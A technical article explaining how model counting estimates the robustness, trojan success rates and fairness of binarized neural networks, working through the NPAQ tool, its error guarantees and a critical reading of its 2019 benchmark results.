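# Counting-based estimates of robustness, trojan success and fairness in binarized neural networks

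## What it means to count a binarized network's failures

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and activations take only the values +1 and −1. It stores each weight in one bit instead of the usual 32 or 64 and does most of its arithmetic with bit operations, which suits embedded devices with little memory. BNNs are also easier to analyse. If the input is a string of bits too, the whole network is a Boolean function, and a question about its behaviour, such as whether any small change to an image changes its label, can be expressed as a logical formula. A SAT solver can decide whether the formula has a solution, and a model counter computes or estimates how many solutions it has. Since 2019, researchers have used these counts to quantify three kinds of failure: small perturbations that change a label, planted triggers ("trojans") that force a label, and sensitive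 attributes such as gender that influence a decision.

### The network

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on exact counting, describes a BNN as a chain of blocks. In each internal block, a neuron multiplies every incoming ±1 value by a ±1 weight, adds up the products and a bias, rescales the sum with a few constants from training (batch normalisation), and outputs +1 if the result is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The last block computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. "Binarized" refers only to the weights and the values passed between blocks (activations); the biases and rescaling constants remain real numbers. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) uses the term more loosely, to include networks in which only the weights or only the activations are binary.

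The real-valued constants can be removed without changing what a neuron computes. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the counting tool NPAQ, gives an example. Its neuron has three inputs, all with weight +1, a bias of −2.0, and rescaling constants of 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and −0.37. With all the constants moved to one side, the condition for the neuron to output +1 is x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87. Each input is ±1, so the sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the condition holds exactly when at least two of the three inputs are +1.

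Every neuron in an internal block reduces to a threshold test whose output is true exactly when at least k of the inputs are true, with an input negated wherever its weight is −1. From here on we write 0 for −1, as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does. A linear change of variable converts one notation into the other.

### "Is there one?" and "how many?"

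A property is a condition on a network's inputs and outputs that is true or false in each case. It usually describes the failure itself, such as "this input differs from that image in at most two bits, and it gets a different label". Yes/no verification decides whether at least one input meets the condition. Quantitative verification computes or estimates how many do. The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives a minimal example. The formula "(p or not q) and (q or not p)" is satisfiable, so the yes/no answer is yes, and its count is 2, since p and q can be both true or both false.

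Whether a small change to an input can make a trained classifier fail is often predictable. Training on a finite sample usually leaves some error, and in a space of many dimensions even a small set of misclassified inputs is close to almost every other input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prove a version of this for inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. For any classification problem on these inputs and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them, an adversary needs on average no more than about 1.17√n flips to turn an input into one that the classifier gets wrong, when n is large. That is 37 flips for 1,000 bits and 117 for 10,000, so the share of the input that has to change falls from 3.7% to 1.2%. The proof uses the fact that, among all sets containing a given share of the bit strings, balls (all strings within some number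 of flips of a center) grow most slowly when one adds every string within a few flips. Even a ball containing 1% of the strings grows to contain half of them within about 1.17√n flips.

Diochnos and colleagues note that such bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or speech. The theorem also does not guarantee a failure within two or five flips of a particular image. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) prove a worst-case result for a single flip in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They show that no non-trivial class of functions can be learned robustly under every input distribution from a reasonable number of examples if an adversary can flip one bit. The evidence for real images is empirical. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) measures how often random noise causes a misclassification for each test image in CIFAR,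 a collection of small photographs. Even networks trained with noise made many errors around most of the images. These networks were not BNNs, but measuring how often noise causes errors is similar to counting failures.

Zhang and colleagues write that an adversarial input "almost surely exists", and Yang and colleagues call purely yes/no queries "potentially uninformative". Both points are fair, but they apply only when the answer is "yes", which shows that there is at least one failure but not whether failures make up a millionth of the cases or half of them. A "no" proves that the count is zero, the best possible result.

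### A network with three inputs

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network small enough to check by hand. It has three input bits, five hidden neurons and one output, which is 1 only when all five hidden neurons are 1. The first neuron, v1, is the one above, which is 1 when at least two of the input bits are 1. Each of the others is 0 on exactly one three-bit input, written in the order x1x2x3: v2 on 010, v3 on 100, v4 on 001 and v5 on 110. (The preprint prints v5 twice, with different negations, and only the version given here reproduces its truth table.) This network, f, outputs 1 on 011, 101 and 111, which are the inputs where x3 is 1 and at least one of the other two bits is 1.

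Now suppose an attacker wants inputs with the trigger x3 = 1 to receive the target label 0. The attacker tries two alterations. The first, f1, sets all nine weights leading into v2, v3 and v4 to zero, so those neurons are always 1. The second, f2, sets only the weight from x2 to v1 to zero, and v1 then requires both x1 and x3.

| x1 x2 x3 | Trigger present? | f | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
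| 0 0 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four inputs carry the trigger. The original network f sends one of them, 001, to label 0, so the attacker's success rate is 25%. The altered network f1 has nine changed weights but gives the same outputs as f, so its rate is also 25%. The other altered network, f2, has one changed weight and sends both 001 and 011 to label 0, which doubles the rate to 50%.

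A yes/no verifier checking the property "trigger present and label 0" reports that such an input exists for all three networks, and it could return the same example, 001, each time. Only the count distinguishes f2 from the other two. The count is above zero even for the untouched network, because some inputs with the trigger receive the target label without any attack. A trigger's success rate therefore means little without the same network's rate before the attack.

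The example uses a weight of 0, which a BNN does not strictly allow. The published constraint also keeps the threshold at two, which amounts to shifting the neuron's bias as well. If the attacker only zeroed x2's weight in the ±1 arithmetic, the condition would become x1 + x3 ≥ −0.87, or "at least one of the two", and f2 would compute the same function as f. These details don't affect the point about counting, but they matter to anyone who reworks the example from the weights.

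### The fraction and its denominator

The count is the number of inputs that meet the condition. To turn it into a fraction, one has to choose a set of inputs to divide by. Baluta and colleagues define the general fraction as the count divided by 2ⁿ, the number of possible strings of n input bits, which gives 1/8 and 2/8 for the toy networks. The 25% and 50% above come from dividing by the four inputs that carry the trigger, which is the natural set for a question about triggers. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the denominator is stated.

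Either way, every input in the set has the same weight, so the fraction is the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the set meets the condition. It is also the probability of meeting such an input in use only if the inputs in use are uniformly distributed.

### Three questions as formulas

Robustness starts from a reference input r with a reference label L. The condition on another input x is that it lies within k flipped bits of r and receives a different label:

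> Σⱼ (rⱼ ⊕ xⱼ) ≤ k and f(x) ≠ L

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so the sum is the number of differing positions, or the Hamming distance. Dividing the count by the number of inputs within distance k gives the adversarial fraction. In the toy network, if r = 111, with label 1, and k = 1, four inputs are within distance k (111 itself, 011, 101 and 110). Of these, f gives a different label to one and f2 to two. For an input of 100 bits, 5,051 strings are within two flips, few enough to run through the network one at a time, but about 79 million are within five. Baluta and colleagues give the size of this set as "m choose k" for an input of m bits, which strictly is the number of strings at distance exactly k (4,950 for two flips in 100 bits). The difference is small here, but a reader who wants to reproduce a percentage needs to know which number is the denominator.

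A perturbation can change the network's label without making it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues separate three definitions of failure that papers tend to mix. These compare the network's output on the perturbed input with its output on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the perturbed input. The three agree when the network classifies the original correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. If the network misclassifies r but switches to the correct label on an input two flips away, that input still counts toward the adversarial fraction under the first definition.

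Whether the fraction of failing inputs is the right measure depends on the threat. An attacker who searches needs only one adversarial input, preferably a close one, and gains little from a million more, so the distance to the nearest failure matters more. The fraction matters for random disturbance and for defences such as smoothing, in which the network's owner adds random noise to each input and takes the majority label. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, draws two classifiers that the two measures rank in opposite order. In the first, the nearest misclassified point is further away, but most points in the surrounding region are misclassified. The second has a failure close by but few failures overall. Smoothing gives the right result for the second classifier but not the first.

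The trojan question fixes some positions and leaves the others free. Let M be the positions that the trigger occupies and t the pattern it puts there:

> xⱼ = tⱼ for every j in M, and f(x) = target label

If the trigger fixes |M| of the n input bits, the remaining bits can be filled in 2^(n − |M|) ways. This is the natural denominator, and dividing the count by it gives the counted trigger success. With 100 input bits and a nine-bit trigger, the denominator is about 2.5 × 10²⁷ inputs.

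Fairness needs two records at once. Let S be the sensitive positions, say the ones that encode gender, and s₁ and s₂ two values for them. Records a and b are identical except that a carries s₁ and b carries s₂:

> aᵢ = s₁ᵢ and bᵢ = s₂ᵢ for i in S; aᵢ = bᵢ for every other i; f(a) ≠ f(b)

The flip rate is the share of such pairs for which the decision changes. Baluta and colleagues write three formulas, one for pairs with equal outputs, one for pairs where the output rises from a to b, and one for pairs where it falls. The first counts agreement, so a high number is good. The other two add up to the flip rate, and their separate values show which group the network favours. If x2 is the sensitive attribute in the toy network, f changes its decision for one of the four pairs (001 against 011) and f2 for none, since its output does not depend on x2. The alteration that doubled the trigger's success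 also reduced the flip rate to zero, so a good count on one property is no evidence about another.

Equal weighting is more of a problem for some of these questions than for others. For robustness, every input is a near neighbour of a real image, and equal weighting treats all flips alike, whether they fall on a pen stroke or in an empty corner. For trojan success, the set contains every possible filling of the free pixels, and nearly all of those look like static. For fairness, it contains every record that the encoding permits, including implausible ones such as a fourteen-year-old with a doctorate. Even an exact count over such a set can be a poor guide to how a network will treat real handwritten digits or job applicants. Baluta and colleagues mention weighted counting, in which more likely inputs count for more, as a way to reflect a realistic distribution, but leave it to future work.

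### Why counting is hard

Eight inputs can be listed in a table, but 2¹⁰⁰ are too many. Even deciding whether any input makes a BNN output +1 is difficult in general. Goyal and Dutta prove that this problem is NP-complete: a proposed input is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Their proof builds logic gates out of neurons. A weight of −1 acts as "not". A neuron that adds three ±1 inputs and a constant 2 outputs −1 only if all three are −1, so it acts as "or". A neuron that adds m inputs and subtracts m − 1 outputs +1 only if all of them are +1, so it acts as "and". A BNN built from these parts can compute any Boolean formula, so deciding whether it can output +1 is as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula can be true.

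Exact counting is harder still. Baluta and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose individual solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns any formula into a BNN and a property with exactly the same number of solutions, so a fast exact counter for BNNs would also work for all formulas. The same construction rules out a polynomial-time method that approximates every such count with guaranteed accuracy, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists doubt. These results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. In practice, a tool either computes the exact count, which is infeasible for some networks, or calls a SAT solver repeatedly and returns an estimate with a stated margin of error.

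## Producing a count and reading its error bounds

NPAQ estimates the count by turning a trained BNN and a property into one Boolean formula and passing the formula to ApproxMC3, an approximate model counter. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ beforehand. The estimate then lies within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

### From the network to a formula

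NPAQ first converts each neuron's threshold test from ±1 values to bits. The condition for the example neuron in the previous section was x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87. Writing each input as 2b − 1, where b is 0 or 1, gives 2(b1 + b2 + b3) − 3 ≥ −0.87, which simplifies to b1 + b2 + b3 ≥ 1.065. The left side is always a whole number, so Baluta and colleagues round the right side up:

> b1 + b2 + b3 ≥ 2

For the output layer, NPAQ adds one bit for each pair of classes. The bit is 1 when the first class scores at least as high as the second, and the network's label is the class that wins all its comparisons. Each comparison is again a threshold test on the bits of the last hidden layer.

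Model counters take a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of OR clauses that must all be true. NPAQ produces this form using sorting circuits, which move all the 1s among n bits to the front. The c-th output of such a circuit is 1 exactly when at least c of the bits are 1. The clauses describe the circuit gate by gate, and the whole formula grows in proportion to the size of the network.

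These circuits add helper variables, which can make a count too high. In the altered network f2 from the previous section, the first hidden neuron requires both x1 and x3. Its circuit has two outputs. The first, y1, may be 1 only if at least one input is 1, and the second, y2, may be 1 only if both are. Requiring y2 = 1 forces x1 and x3 to be 1 but leaves y1 free to be 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions for a single input pattern. This would not affect a yes/no verifier, but a counter would return twice the right number. NPAQ avoids the problem by using projected model counting, which counts over the input bits only, so each input pattern counts once however many ways there are to fill in the helper variables.

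Baluta and colleagues prove that the method preserves the count when many such encodings are joined. Baluta later reported and corrected a mistake in the published condition for joining them. The corrected condition is that the helper variables of one encoding must not appear anywhere in the other. NPAQ introduces separate helper variables for each threshold test, so the mistake seems to have affected the proof but not the counts.

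Further clauses encode the property. Another threshold test limits the number of flipped bits, and a fairness formula contains two copies of the network, one for each record.

A user runs *NPAQ* with one command. According to the tool's instructions (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the user specifies the network's architecture, the dataset, the image size and the number of bits that may flip for a robustness query. The tool picks a random image unless the user supplies one. It can also stop after writing the formula, so anyone who distrusts its counter, or has a faster one, can run a different counter on the same file.

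### Counting one cell

ApproxMC3 uses random parity conditions to split the solutions into cells, and counts only one cell. Each condition requires a randomly chosen group of input bits to contain an even (or odd) number of 1s. One condition splits the solutions roughly in half, and m conditions split them into 2^m cells of roughly equal size. The counter searches for a number of conditions that makes a cell small enough for a SAT solver to list all its solutions, then multiplies the size of that cell by 2^m. If the cell holds 60 solutions after 30 conditions, the estimate is 60 × 2³⁰, or about 64 billion. Soos and Meel designed the SAT solver behind ApproxMC3, described in *BIRD*, for formulas that mix ordinary clauses with parity conditions.

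The chosen cell may be unusually full or empty, so a single run is not very reliable. For the original ApproxMC, *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) proves that if a run returns a count, that count is within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − e^(−3/2), or about 78%. Some runs return nothing. The counter therefore repeats the procedure with new random conditions and reports the median, which is outside the permitted range only if more than half of the runs miss on the same side. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) shows that the usual analysis of ApproxMC gave loose bounds on how often this happens. A δ of 0.2 is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate, and the real rate may be much lower.

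Some results look oddly precise because each estimate is a small number divided by a power of two. One of NPAQ's trojan success rates, for example, is 39.06%, which is 25/64. The decimals don't indicate accuracy. Under the settings that Baluta and colleagues used, the guaranteed range around this figure is 22% to 70%.

### The 2019 benchmark

Baluta and colleagues trained BNNs of four architectures. The smallest had hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. The others had one hidden layer of 100, two of 100 and 50, and three of 200, 100 and 100. They trained some networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, with the images shrunk to 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels, and others to predict from 66 bits of census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Counting snapshots taken during training as separate models, they had 84 networks with between 4,692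 and 53,010 parameters. They compare the largest with LeNet-5, a well-known digit recogniser with about 61,000 parameters.

The networks and properties produced 1,056 formulas. Each count ran on one processor core with 4 GB of memory and a limit of 24 hours, and NPAQ finished 1,025 of them, or 97.1%. The formulas were very unequal, however, in how many inputs they covered:

| Property | Networks | Formulas | Candidate inputs per formula | Timeouts |
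|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, ordinary training | 4 | 480 | 5,051 to about 75 million | 26 |
| Robustness, adversarial training | 16 | 480 | 5,051 | 0 |
| Trojans | 60 | 60 | 2⁹⁶ | 5 |
| Fairness | 4 | 36 | up to 2⁶⁶ | 0 |

All the formulas for adversarially trained networks, and a quarter of those for ordinary ones, allow only two flipped bits. A short program could have counted these 600 formulas, more than half the benchmark, exactly by trying every input. None of them timed out, so they raise the success rate but show little about how well NPAQ handles harder formulas. NPAQ solved 425 of the other 456 (93%). The 91 trojan and fairness formulas it solved are stronger evidence, because 2⁶⁶ inputs, let alone 2⁹⁶, are too many to try one by one.

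Depth was the main obstacle. The network with three hidden layers accounts for 27 of the 31 timeouts, including 17 of the 30 images tested with five-bit perturbations. Nearly all the time went into counting. Writing a formula took at most a minute, even though the largest had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. NPAQ finished 93.2% of the formulas within 12 hours and only another 3.9% in the next 12. The share of inputs that satisfied the property made little difference to the time.

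Much of this can be rerun, because *NPAQ Benchmarks*, by Baluta, Shen and colleagues, describes a public set of the formulas, with perturbations of two and three bits. The set omits the deepest of the four architectures, so it contains few of the cases on which the counter failed in 2019.

### What the guarantee permits

Unless they state otherwise, Baluta and colleagues use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which means that the true count is within a factor of 1.8 of the estimate with probability at least 80%. A reported 10% may therefore mean a true value anywhere from 5.6% to 18%, and a reported 1% may mean anywhere from 0.56% to 1.8%.

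This type of guarantee works best for small fractions. When it holds, an estimate of zero means that the count is exactly zero, and a fraction of one in a billion has the same relative precision as one of 10%. Random sampling would need an enormous number of samples to match that precision for such a small fraction. For large fractions, the range is almost useless, because any reported value above 55.6% could correspond to a true value of 100%. It is therefore better to count the rarer outcome. Suppose that a network gives the same decision to 90% of paired records. If NPAQ counts the agreements and reports 90%, the guarantee allows between 50% and 100%, so the disagreements could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. If it counts the disagreements and reports 10%, they lie between 5.6% and 18%.

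Comparing two networks is harder than measuring one, because the two estimates can err in opposite directions. If NPAQ reports 10% for one network and 30% for another, the true values could be 18% and 16.7%, which would reverse the order. For the order to be certain, the larger estimate divided by 1.8 must exceed the smaller one multiplied by 1.8, so the estimates must differ by a factor of more than 1.8², or 3.24. If one network's estimate is 10%, the other's would have to be more than 32.4%. Even then, the order is certain only if both estimates are within tolerance, and with δ = 0.2 for each, this is guaranteed with a probability of only 60%.

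For each network and perturbation size, Baluta and colleagues estimate the count for 30 images and report the mean, which carries no useful guarantee of its own. If all 30 estimates are within a factor of 1.8 of the true counts, their mean is within the same factor of the true mean. But at δ = 0.2 each estimate has up to a 20% chance of missing by more than that, so the expected number of misses is up to six. If the runs are independent and fail as often as δ permits, the chance that all 30 are within tolerance is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of a miss, so one estimate that is far too high can pull up the mean.

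A smaller δ would fix this. For an 80% chance that all 30 estimates are good, each needs a δ of 0.2/30, or about 0.007. The extra time goes mostly to repeated runs. In a test at ε = 0.1, Baluta and colleagues lowered δ from 0.2 to 0.01, and the time for two fairness formulas rose nearly fivefold, from about 3 hours to about 15. A third formula, which had taken 8.79 hours, no longer finished in 24. At ε = 0.8 the same three formulas took 16 to 20 minutes each, so they would have stayed under two hours even with a fivefold increase. The robustness formulas on the deepest network were already too slow to allow such an increase.

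### Guaranteed and observed error

There is good evidence that ApproxMC's estimates are usually much more accurate than it guarantees. Baluta and colleagues tested how much the tolerance matters by counting three fairness formulas again at different tolerances, for the network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. Each count is the number of cases in which changing one sensitive attribute raises the predicted income. The table gives the natural logarithm of each count, the hours it took and the error its tolerance permits. All counts used δ = 0.2.

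| ε | A reported 10% may stand for | Factor needed to order two estimates | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.6% to 18% | 3.24 | 39.13 (0.34 h) | 40.73 (0.27 h) | 41.91 (0.27 h) |
| 0.5 | 6.7% to 15% | 2.25 | 39.09 (0.80 h) | 40.65 (0.42 h) | 41.88 (0.40 h) |
| 0.3 | 7.7% to 13% | 1.69 | 39.08 (1.35 h) | 40.64 (0.68 h) | 41.81 (0.62 h) |
| 0.1 | 9.1% to 11% | 1.21 | 39.10 (8.79 h) | 40.68 (3.10 h) | 41.82 (3.23 h) |

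The logarithms of the counts hardly change when ε is reduced from 0.8 to 0.1. The largest gap in any column is 0.10, for gender, or a difference of about 10% in the count itself. An error at the limit allowed by ε = 0.8 would have produced a gap of almost 0.6. The running time rose by a factor of 11 to 12 for race and gender and 26 for marital status. Baluta and colleagues report a 16-fold increase, which is roughly the average of the three.

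They conclude that a tighter tolerance does not improve precision much for these formulas. That is true of the estimates, but a tighter tolerance also supports a stronger claim. Someone who has only the estimate at ε = 0.8 can rule out very little, even if that estimate is close to the truth.

Runs of one counter could in principle share an error, so agreement between settings does not guarantee accuracy. The strictest runs provide a better check because their error bounds are narrow. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the logarithms were 40.68 for race and 41.81 for gender. For marital status, the strictest run to finish had δ = 0.05 and gave 39.07. These counts are within 10% of the true counts with probabilities of 99%, 99% and 95% respectively. The quick estimates in the first row of the table differ only slightly from these counts, so all three are within a factor of 1.25 of the truth with a joint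 probability of at least 93%, whereas their own guarantee was a factor of 1.8. This is a strong result for three formulas, but all three concern fairness and the same small network. The test included no robustness or trojan formula and nothing from the deepest architecture.

Comparisons with exact counters on other problems also found errors well below the guaranteed bounds. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), which introduced ApproxMC, used 95 formulas that an exact counter could also solve and found an error of about 4%, against a guarantee of 75%. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), the doctoral thesis of Kuldeep Meel, who later worked on NPAQ, made the same kind of comparison for the second version at ε = 0.8. Every estimate was within tolerance, and the geometric mean of the errors was 2.1%. The counter's developers made both comparisons before NPAQ existed, using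 formulas that exact counters can handle. Errors might differ on large formulas from neural networks, and a direct check on BNNs became possible only when BDD4BNN produced exact counts in 2021.

If errors of a few percent are typical, the true value behind a reported 10% is most likely close to 10%, and a difference between reported values of 10% and 15% is probably real. The guarantee doesn't support either conclusion. This matters most when a claim depends on a single count, such as a safety claim about one network, because a low average error across many formulas doesn't rule out a large error on that one. In that case, the analyst can rerun the count with a smaller ε and δ, which requires the additional computation shown in the table.

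## Robustness: the fraction of perturbations that change a label

Baluta and colleagues first used NPAQ to estimate how often a small change to an image of a digit changes the label a BNN assigns. They trained one network for each of their four architectures on the 10 × 10 MNIST images and drew 30 test images at random. For every network and image, they estimated how many ways of flipping two, three, four or five pixels change the label, for a total of 480 counts.

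A flip is a fairly large change at this resolution, since each pixel covers the area of about eight pixels in the original 28 × 28 image. Two flips alter 2% of the picture and five alter 5%. Five well-chosen flips might even turn one digit into another, which would make a new label correct, but five random flips should rarely do that.

The table gives the average number of adversarial inputs per image and, in brackets, the average adversarial fraction.

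| Architecture (hidden layers) | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100) | 76% | 561 (11.10%) | 26,631 (16.47%) | 685,415 (17.48%) | 16,765,457 (22.27%) |
| 2 (50, 20) | 79% | 789 (15.63%) | 35,156 (21.74%) | 928,964 (23.69%) | 21,011,934 (27.91%) |
| 3 (100, 50) | 80% | 518 (10.25%) | 24,015 (14.85%) | 638,530 (16.28%) | 18,096,758 (24.04%), 4 timeouts |
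| 4 (200, 100, 100) | 88% | 664 (13.15%) | 25,917 (16.03%), 1 timeout | 830,129 (21.17%), 4 timeouts | 29,138,314 (38.70%), 17 timeouts |

The first entry, 11.1%, is 561 out of the 5,051 inputs within two flips of an image: the image itself, 100 inputs with one flipped pixel and 4,950 with two. The percentages in the other columns match denominators that count only the inputs at exactly the stated distance: 161,700 for three flips, 3,921,225 for four and 75,287,520 for five. But the formula that Baluta and colleagues give for the property allows any distance up to the limit. If their counts follow that formula, the denominators should include the closer inputs too, and the percentages are slightly too high. The 22.27% in the first row would become 21.12%. This doesn't affect comparisons within a column, where all four networks have the same denominator.

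If someone flips two random pixels in one of these images, architecture 1 gives a label other than the reference label about one time in nine. With five random pixels, it does so a little more than one time in five. Between those two columns, the number of adversarial inputs grows by a factor of 30,000 and the number of possible inputs by a factor of 15,000, so the fraction only doubles. Baluta and colleagues remark that the number of adversarial inputs increases with the number of flips, as expected. The growth of the fraction is more informative, because a larger region nearly always contains more adversarial inputs.

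Very different networks can have the same average over 30 images. The 11.10% could come from 30 images with a fraction of about 11% each, or from three images where every perturbation changes the label, one where a third of them do and 26 where none do. The difference matters for the majority vote in smoothing. If the noise is a random choice among these perturbations, smoothing can lose the reference label only on images where the fraction is at least half. If the 11.10% average is accurate, there are at most six such images out of 30.

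### What a yes/no verifier would have returned

None of the 16 published averages is zero, so a yes/no verifier would have answered "yes" to at least one query for every combination of network and perturbation size. The averages aren't enough to work out how many of the 480 queries it would have answered "no".

In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks with the same layer sizes as architectures 1 to 3. For ten images per network, they calculated how many flips the network tolerates before its first error. The network classified the original image correctly in 17 of the 30 cases. Ten of those 17 had an adversarial input within two flips, 13 within three, 16 within four and all 17 within five.

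This is roughly what theory suggests. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that adversarial inputs at a small Hamming distance arise naturally from dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. The argument concerns real-valued inputs, where a changed coordinate can take any value, so it doesn't directly apply to pixels that can only flip.

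At five flips, yes/no answers would probably have been the same for nearly every image and could not have separated the four networks, while the estimated fractions range from 22% to 39%. At two flips, yes/no answers would have been more useful. A "no" proves that no attacker can change that image's label with two flips, and the share of images with a "no" is a graded measure of robustness. The average fraction can't replace this share, because a network with a low average may still have an adversarial input near every image.

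A yes/no verifier would also have needed less computation, since ApproxMC solves many yes/no problems to produce a single estimate. It might well have answered some of the 26 queries in this table on which NPAQ timed out.

### Which network has the fewest adversarial inputs?

Architecture 1 has the fewest adversarial inputs of the four architectures only at five flips. Architecture 3 has 7% to 10% fewer than architecture 1 in each of the first three columns of the table, and architecture 4 has slightly fewer at three flips. These counts don't support the conclusion of Baluta and colleagues that architecture 1, despite its lower accuracy, has fewer adversarial inputs than the other three for up to five flips. The claim and the table both reappear unchanged in Baluta's 2023 thesis.

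They also conclude that architecture 4 has the highest accuracy and the most adversarial inputs. This too is true only at five flips. Architecture 2 has the most adversarial inputs in the other three columns. The table does not show robustness falling as accuracy rises, although the two conclusions together suggest that it does. In order of increasing accuracy, the fractions of adversarial inputs for up to two flips are 11.10%, 15.63%, 10.25% and 13.15%.

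Both conclusions therefore depend on the five-flip column, which is the least reliable because of its timeouts. NPAQ finished only 13 of the 30 images for architecture 4, so the 38.70% is an average over those 13. If the other 17 images had no adversarial inputs, the average over all 30 would be 16.8%. If every perturbation of those 17 were adversarial, it would be 73.4%. For architecture 3, which is missing four images, the same calculation gives a range of 20.8% to 34.2%. Only architectures 1 and 2 have results for all 30 images. Architecture 1's 22.27% falls inside both ranges, so even with exact counts for the finished images, we could not tell from this column which of architectures 1, 3 and 4 is the most robust.

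The extremes are unlikely, but the missing images may well differ from the others. Between four and five flips, the average fraction rises by a factor of 1.27 for architecture 1 and 1.18 for architecture 2, neither of which has any timeouts in these columns. It rises by a factor of 1.48 for architecture 3 and 1.83 for architecture 4. The networks with the most missing images have the steepest rise. This could be a real difference between the networks, or NPAQ may tend to finish the images with high fractions. Baluta and colleagues found that the fraction has little influence on NPAQ's running time, but they could only check this for formulas that finished. A fairer comparison would use the same 13 images for all four networks and all perturbation sizes.

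The counter's guarantee is also too loose to order the estimates within any column. Two estimates would have to differ by a factor of more than 3.24, and the largest factor within a column is 1.74. If NPAQ's errors were as small here as in the tests described earlier, the factor of about 1.5 between architectures 2 and 3 in the first three columns would be a real difference for these images. The gap of 7% to 10% between architectures 1 and 3 would be less certain, although errors partly cancel in an average over 30 images. But those tests did not include robustness formulas, and exact counts later showed larger errors on queries of this kind, as the next section describes.

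Even if the counts were exact, the averages would depend on which images happened to be chosen. At up to two flips, the averages for architectures 1 and 3 differ by 0.85 percentage points, and a 26-point difference on one of the 30 images would be enough to produce that gap. Baluta and colleagues also trained only one plain network per architecture for this test, so a difference between two networks may come from randomness in training rather than from the number or size of the layers. The table covers only four networks and 30 images, so it is weak evidence about architectures in general.

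### Different from which label?

The reference label can be the true digit or the label the network gives to the original image. The choice matters only for images the network misclassifies, but these networks misclassify between 12% and 24% of test images.

If a network labels an image of a 7 as 1, it will probably also label most slightly altered versions of the image as 1. The adversarial fraction is then close to zero if the reference label is the network's own answer, and the image looks very robust. If the reference label is the true digit, the fraction is close to 100%, and even the unaltered image counts as adversarial.

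This can change a comparison between networks considerably. Suppose that two networks have accuracies of 76% and 88%, and that both change their own answer on exactly 10% of the perturbations of every image. Measured against their own answers, both have an adversarial fraction of 10%. Measured against the true digits, the less accurate network scores at least 29.2%:

> 0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 90% = 29.2%

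The second term comes from the misclassified images, where 90% of the perturbed inputs keep the wrong label. Some of the remaining 10% may get a different wrong label, which would raise the total a little. The same sum for the more accurate network gives at least 19.6%. This makes it look much more robust, although flipped pixels change the labels of both networks equally often.

Published work uses both conventions. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) describes the attacker's goal as making the network's prediction differ from its prediction for the original input. Zhang and colleagues use the true class. Baluta and colleagues' wording fits either convention. They define an adversarial example as an input that the network classifies differently after a small perturbation, which suggests a comparison with the network's own answer, but they also describe the count as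 the number of inputs that the network misclassifies, which suggests a comparison with the true digit.

Baluta and colleagues avoid the problem on the tool's project page by describing adversarial examples as starting from an image that the network classifies correctly. The two conventions agree for such images. But they drew the 30 images at random and used the same ones for every network. Architecture 1, with 76% accuracy, should misclassify about seven of them, and architecture 4, with 88%, about four.

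The reported numbers fit better if perturbed labels were compared with the network's own answer rather than the true digit. If architecture 1 misclassified seven of the 30 images and kept the wrong label on most perturbations, those images would add about 20 percentage points to an average measured against the true digits. The reported average for up to two flips is only 11.10%. The comparison could still have been with the true digits if the sample contained unusually few difficult images, but at 76% accuracy the chance of three or fewer errors in 30 is only about 5%. Misclassified images may also lie close to the correct region, so that many small changes correct the error.

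If that is right, the table measures how stable the networks' answers are, correct or not. A network that labels every image as 1 would have no adversarial inputs, but it would fail on about 90% of the perturbations when measured against the true digits. Anyone who ranks networks by stability therefore has to consider accuracy too. A cleaner design would count perturbations only around images that all the networks classify correctly, where the choice of convention makes no difference, and report the other errors separately.

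### Adversarial training

Baluta and colleagues also used NPAQ to test an earlier attack study's suggestion that plain BNNs may be more robust than BNNs hardened by adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial inputs to the training data. They generated these inputs with the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that uses the slope of the network's error to decide which pixels to change, and allowed up to two flips.

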